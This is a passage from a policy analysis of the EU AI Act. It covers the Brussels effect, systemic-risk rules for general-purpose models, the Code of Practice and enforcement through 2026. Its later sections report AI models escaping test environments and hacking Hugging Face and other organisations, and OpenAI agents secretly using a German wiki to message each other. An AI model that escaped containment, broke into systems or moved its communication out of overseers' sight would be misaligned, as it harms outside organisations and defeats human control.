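- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes a product dearer or slightly worse.
- Separate versions are expensive to maintain.

The last condition varies most between AI products. If a requirement affects an early design decision, such as the choice of training data, a company may have to split development at that point and maintain two versions. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected a de facto effect for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal software, and especially among large American technology companies. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, because those markets are more regional and a seller may have no foreign version to change.

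Siegmann and Anderljung also expected some governments to copy parts of the Act, which is known as the de jure effect. A government might think the rules are well designed, or want to spare companies that already comply with them from having to follow a second set. The EU might also encourage copying by promoting the rules in international negotiations or attaching them to trade deals. They considered copying particularly likely in countries that trade heavily with the EU, and more likely in China than in the United States.

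Two of their conditions look weaker now than in 2022. They credited the EU with high regulatory capacity, and the missed deadlines count against that, at least for technical standards. The other condition was strict regulation, but the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. A company can prepare for those rules, but it has little reason to redesign its products worldwide around standards it has not seen.

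### The evidence from companies

In 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation published an analysis of disclosures by 2,973 companies worldwide and described the results as evidence of a Brussels effect. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports the main finding, that 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU.

That percentage represents a small number of companies. Only 13% of the sample, about 386 companies, had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of these, about 205, referred to the AI Act. If 47% of those are based outside the EU, the finding covers about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. About 34 of the 96, or 35%, are American.

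The 47% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all 2,973 companies is based outside the EU. If that share is well above 47%, foreign companies cite the Act less often than European ones, as expected for a European law. The Foundation's wording was more careful than the headline. It called the effect "not yet broad-based" and found it concentrated where companies had the strongest market reasons to align.

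Meta, Airbnb and Mastercard are among the American companies that have named the AI Act as a business risk in their annual reports to investors (Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act*). A company can give that warning without changing its products or adopting any European rules.

Even real compliance by a foreign company may not be a Brussels effect in Bradford's sense. The Act binds companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU, and in some cases those whose systems produce results used there. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates this legal reach from the other ways in which EU standards spread. An American company that adapts its recruitment software for French customers is obeying the law. It shows a de facto Brussels effect only if it makes the same changes for customers in Ohio. Counting citations cannot reveal this, so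 researchers would have to compare the versions of a product that a company sells inside and outside Europe.

There are reasons to expect both outcomes. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times based on the same study, argues that separate governance systems for different markets may prove too complex and legally risky, especially with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But it also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. This is easier with software than with hardware, at least when the change comes late in development.

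The study's strongest evidence for influence comes from a narrow group, American IT companies. One in five of those in the data cites the Act, although the United States has no general federal AI law. This fits the 2022 forecast that large American technology companies would feel the effect most, and suggests that the Act has at least reached the people who write their internal policies.

### Few copies abroad

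Governments have been slower to follow. In 2025, Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, found few governments imitating the EU. Peru had passed two AI laws that echoed the EU's. Brazil's Senate had approved a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, but industry had already weakened some of its provisions and the lower house had yet to vote. Bologa also counted Canada as an imitator, but its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Japan relied mainly on voluntary frameworks.

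South Korea's AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, borrows the European vocabulary of risk and transparency but not the core of the EU's law. Developers of "high-impact" systems can choose whether to seek outside certification, and officials do most of their enforcement after a product is on sale. By Bologa's figures, the largest fine is about €21,000, while the EU's maximum is more than 1,600 times higher.

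Colorado came closer in 2024 with a law on AI used in important decisions such as hiring, but its legislators postponed the law's start date in 2025.

Trade ties with the EU have not spread its AI rules in the way Siegmann and Anderljung expected. The United Kingdom and Switzerland both trade heavily with the EU, but the United Kingdom preferred guidance for individual sectors and Switzerland chose targeted changes to existing laws. Norway is adopting the Act, but as a member of the European Economic Area it routinely takes over single-market law, so its adoption is poor evidence that the EU persuaded it.

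Bologa attributes the lack of laws modelled on the Act to its complexity, early timing and up-front costs. She overstates the costs by writing that start-ups must pay auditors before launch, since most makers of high-risk systems may assess themselves. Her point about timing is stronger. The EU legislated while the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe were still working out common approaches. Other governments could wait to see how the EU's law performed, and so far they have seen the EU postpone rules.

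Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, offers an alternative to seeing Europe as the world's standard-setter: mutual learning, in which governments try different rules and adjust them based on one another's experience. South Korea's selective borrowing fits this account better than it fits a Brussels effect. The Omnibus fits only in part. The EU revised its own law after early experience, but legislators justified the delay by citing problems within the EU.

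A de facto Brussels effect requires no foreign law, so the evidence on companies and the evidence on governments need not agree. A few dozen multinationals could apply European practices abroad even if their own governments ignored the Act. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu warn that exporting the Act could spread weak protection of fundamental rights, because its product-safety approach would spread too. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's figures give some grounds for that concern. Companies that cite the Act tend to have an AI strategy and board oversight, yet even among those most engaged with it, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Across the whole sample, only 12.4% require a person to review individual AI decisions. The high-risk rules did not yet apply when the Foundation collected these data, so companies may do more once they have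 to.

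## Frontier risk and the Commission's approach, 2022 to 2026

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule in August 2025. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The rules for the most capable models deal with frontier risk, the risk that such models will cause severe harm, including through misuse or loss of human control. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include these rules, and they fit awkwardly into a law modelled on product safety.

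### Why the 2021 proposal had no place for these models

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, the use their maker supplies them for. It classed software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not software that recommends films. A large language model has no single purpose. The same model can write a birthday poem, rank CVs or look for flaws in a bank's software, and its maker may not know which use a customer has in mind.

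Under the proposal, a small company that built such a model into a recruitment tool would have become the maker of a high-risk system, while the model's developer, which was best placed to correct a fault, would not have been covered. The company would have struggled to meet the requirements because it could not inspect the training data or retrain the model.

The Council was already working on rules for general-purpose AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the Council agreed a text that applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed separate duties for providers of "foundation models", whatever the models were used for. France, Germany and Italy objected that November, preferring codes of conduct to binding rules. The compromise of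 December 2023 placed light duties on providers of all general-purpose models and heavier duties on providers of the most capable ones.

The light duties require makers to document the model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they are among the most capable.

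### Systemic risk and the computation threshold

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models. A model that enabled thousands of amateurs to attack hospital computers could qualify, while a single biased recruitment tool would not.

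The Act's preamble lists examples of risks, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. Five years earlier, the Commission's expert group could not agree on whether its guidelines should mention artificial general intelligence.

Because capabilities are hard to measure in advance, legislators relied on the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9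 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while a model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 3.6 × 10^25, well above it.

The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. This power matters because the threshold becomes a less reliable measure of capability over time. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, and the threshold doesn't count the computation a model uses to work through a problem after training.

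A company with such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in a few lines, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary and shows makers how to meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every company with a systemic-risk model should assess:

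- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: a model might help someone to carry out an attack or cause an accident.
- Loss of control: people might lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model might enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- Harmful manipulation: someone might use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

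Companies must look for other systemic risks too, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, the company defines levels of severity in advance, tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company should not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. Some developers already worked this way before the Code. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The Code made this method part of European supervision but let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

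Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The Act also binds companies that did not sign, but they have to prove their compliance another way.

Enforcement is harder when a company publishes its model's weights, or parameters, because anyone can then download and run the model. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which developers ranked above leading American models on a coding leaderboard. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but an order to Moonshot would not delete the copies that people already have.

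### Product safety and frontier risk compared

The 2021 proposal was based on different assumptions from those of people who worry mainly about the most capable models. The Act now contains both approaches.

| | Product-safety approach | Frontier-risk approach | The Act's rules on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law regulates | A use, such as ranking job applicants | A capability, such as breaking into computer networks | A capability, with training computation as the first indicator |
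| Which harms count | Harm to the health, safety or rights of people a product affects | Catastrophes, up to human extinction | Large-scale harm, including harm to fundamental rights |
| When duties begin | Before sale | During training and internal use | During training, if the company is going to release the model in the EU |
| How a company shows safety | Technical standards and conformity assessment | Tests of dangerous capabilities, preferably by outsiders | Tests under the Code, until a harmonised standard exists |
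| What the rules are for | Trust, adoption and a single market | Safe development, which may mean slowing or stopping it | A single market and protection from large-scale harm |

The two approaches differ most on timing. A lift can hardly injure the public before it is installed, so a check before sale is early enough. An AI model with internet access can do damage while its developer is still testing it, and thieves can steal a model before its release. For someone concerned with frontier risk, a law that applies only when a model is sold may therefore apply too late.

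Showing that an AI model is safe also differs from showing that other products are safe. A technical standard records what engineers already know about making a product safe, but nobody has comparable knowledge about keeping control of a highly capable AI model. Capability tests can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a clean result may only mean that the testers did not find a way to elicit the dangerous behaviour.

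Defenders of the product-safety approach reasonably argue that a model's capabilities alone do not reveal how much harm it will cause. The ability to find software flaws is useful to a security team and dangerous in the hands of a criminal, and a model far too weak to threaten anyone's life can still harm a rejected job applicant. The Act allows both sets of rules to apply. If a company builds a systemic-risk model into a CV-screening tool, the model's developer answers to the AI Office, and the tool falls under the high-risk rules once they start to apply.

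The purposes of promoting AI adoption and preventing loss of control are harder to combine. *Safer and more transparent AI*, a summary by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), still describes the Act as creating a single market for trustworthy AI and promoting "AI innovation and uptake". On that view, wide adoption counts as success. Someone who fears loss of control would want some models to remain unreleased, however much customers trusted them. The Commission can restrict a dangerous model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, but the Act gives it no explicit power to stop a company from training one.

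### The Hugging Face case

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more powerful, unreleased model. Ten days later, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing.

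These incidents resembled the loss of control and cyber offence that the Code describes, but it was unclear whether the Act covered them. The New York Times reported that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The Act's wording partly supports that reading. Article 2 excludes "research, testing and development" of models before they reach the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that lawyers are unsure how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data. An accidental escape doesn't fit that description well. But legislators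 presumably exempted laboratory tests because such tests don't affect outsiders, and this one did.

Two other provisions help the Commission. The exemption ends when a model reaches the market, and Sol was already OpenAI's flagship. The Act also requires makers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models, so it covers what happens in the laboratory. The Code, which OpenAI signed in full, likewise covers risks throughout a model's life, including the risk that a model might copy itself out of a company's systems.

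The case is weaker for the unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties for systemic-risk models apply only once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI blamed the breach mainly on a research model it never released. The Code can't close this gap, because it is a voluntary document about how to meet legal duties and can't create new ones. A company could therefore run its most dangerous model internally for months and, if it never released the model, fall largely outside the Act.

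The duty to report incidents raises a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The incident exposed another weakness, a gap in the Code's reporting deadlines. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As The Next Web notes, the Code sets no obvious deadline for a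 model that behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. OpenAI eventually filed a report, though the Commission would not say when. Such near misses are valuable evidence about frontier risk, because once a model causes serious harm it may be too late to learn from it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Makers of general-purpose models had been under these duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a company simply for refusing to answer or for blocking an evaluation. This may make a practical difference. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model with the EU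 only in June, after months of requests.

A regulation that took effect on 10 August adds procedural rules on technical access to models, the choice of outside experts and a company's right to respond before the Commission fines it, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions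 about copyright.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests by mid-October, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. On 9 October the European Commission also convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss-of-control incidents. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk).

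By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open within weeks, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A decision on that basis would show how far the Act applies to such research.

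Staffing is a more immediate limit for the AI Office, which supervises several of the world's richest technology companies. The Next Web reported that the unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people in July, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

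The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell urged EU leaders in an open letter to use every enforcement step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to check companies' claims about computation and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what the companies themselves declare (Uuk). The second demand seems more important, because the Commission can only punish failures it knows about, and outsiders, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the agents on the wiki. Self-assessment was also a weakness of the rules for recruitment software, but an inspector can buy that software and test it, which nobody outside the company can do with an unreleased model.

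### From the extinction statement to "pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen took up frontier risk before the AI Act was finished. In her State of the Union speech in September 2023, she quoted a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed that May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. She called for an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, and presented the draft AI Act as a blueprint for the world. In 2025 she emphasized competition and described European AI as essential to the continent's independence.

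Von der Leyen returned to the dangers of AI in her speech of 16 September 2026, warning of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of models that improve themselves. She called on Europe to "pace the frontier", meaning to limit how fast the most advanced models develop. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, referring to chief executives who wanted to slow down (Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*).

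The concrete plan was modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises to bring the main AI developers together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", and to work with other countries on evaluating models. It sets no limit on the pace of development and no criterion for stopping. It justifies action on the strategy's usual grounds, that without addressing the risks "we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities". Von der Leyen added that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier AI without developing it. A region in that position has less to lose from slowing down, which may help explain why the Commission could adopt the idea so readily.

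Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that the speech copied the rhetoric of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "almost wholesale". The warning could still be correct, wherever its wording came from. Her criticism applies better to the plan, because a regulator that supports the industry's own efforts lets the companies choose the pace. A slowdown on their terms could also protect the leading companies from competitors.

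Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed von der Leyen's directness but said the EU still lacked "clear red lines" and independent testing of the strongest models. He also said it had not convincingly explained how it would respond if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. The Act bans certain uses of AI but does not ban any capabilities. Under the Code, a company should hold back a model if it finds the risk unacceptable, but the company itself decides which risks are unacceptable.

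Virkkunen disagrees that the law is inadequate, and in October she called the existing rules sufficient for dealing with rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)). At a conference reported by Uuk, she described the AI Act as a strong basis and argued that regulation that supports innovation also builds the trust innovation depends on. Her argument extends the Commission's original reasoning to the most capable models, and it is most plausible if the rules prevent the kind of accident that GovAI had warned could destroy trust. The summer's incidents count against her claim that the rules suffice, since it remains unclear whether the rules cover an unreleased model. The incidents are a poor test of the law's deterrent effect, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone when they happened.

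Frontier risk also changes what the Commission needs from other countries. The Brussels effect gives the EU influence over companies that want to sell in Europe, but not over a model that its developer keeps in a Californian data centre. The Commission has therefore sought a global agreement on AI safety through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The EU also backs a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

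The main obstacle has been the United States, where President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". The EU renewed its push in November 2026, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress, but expected it to take time (Uuk). An agreement without the United States or China could still pool expertise in testing models, but it would leave out the governments with direct authority over most of the leading developers.
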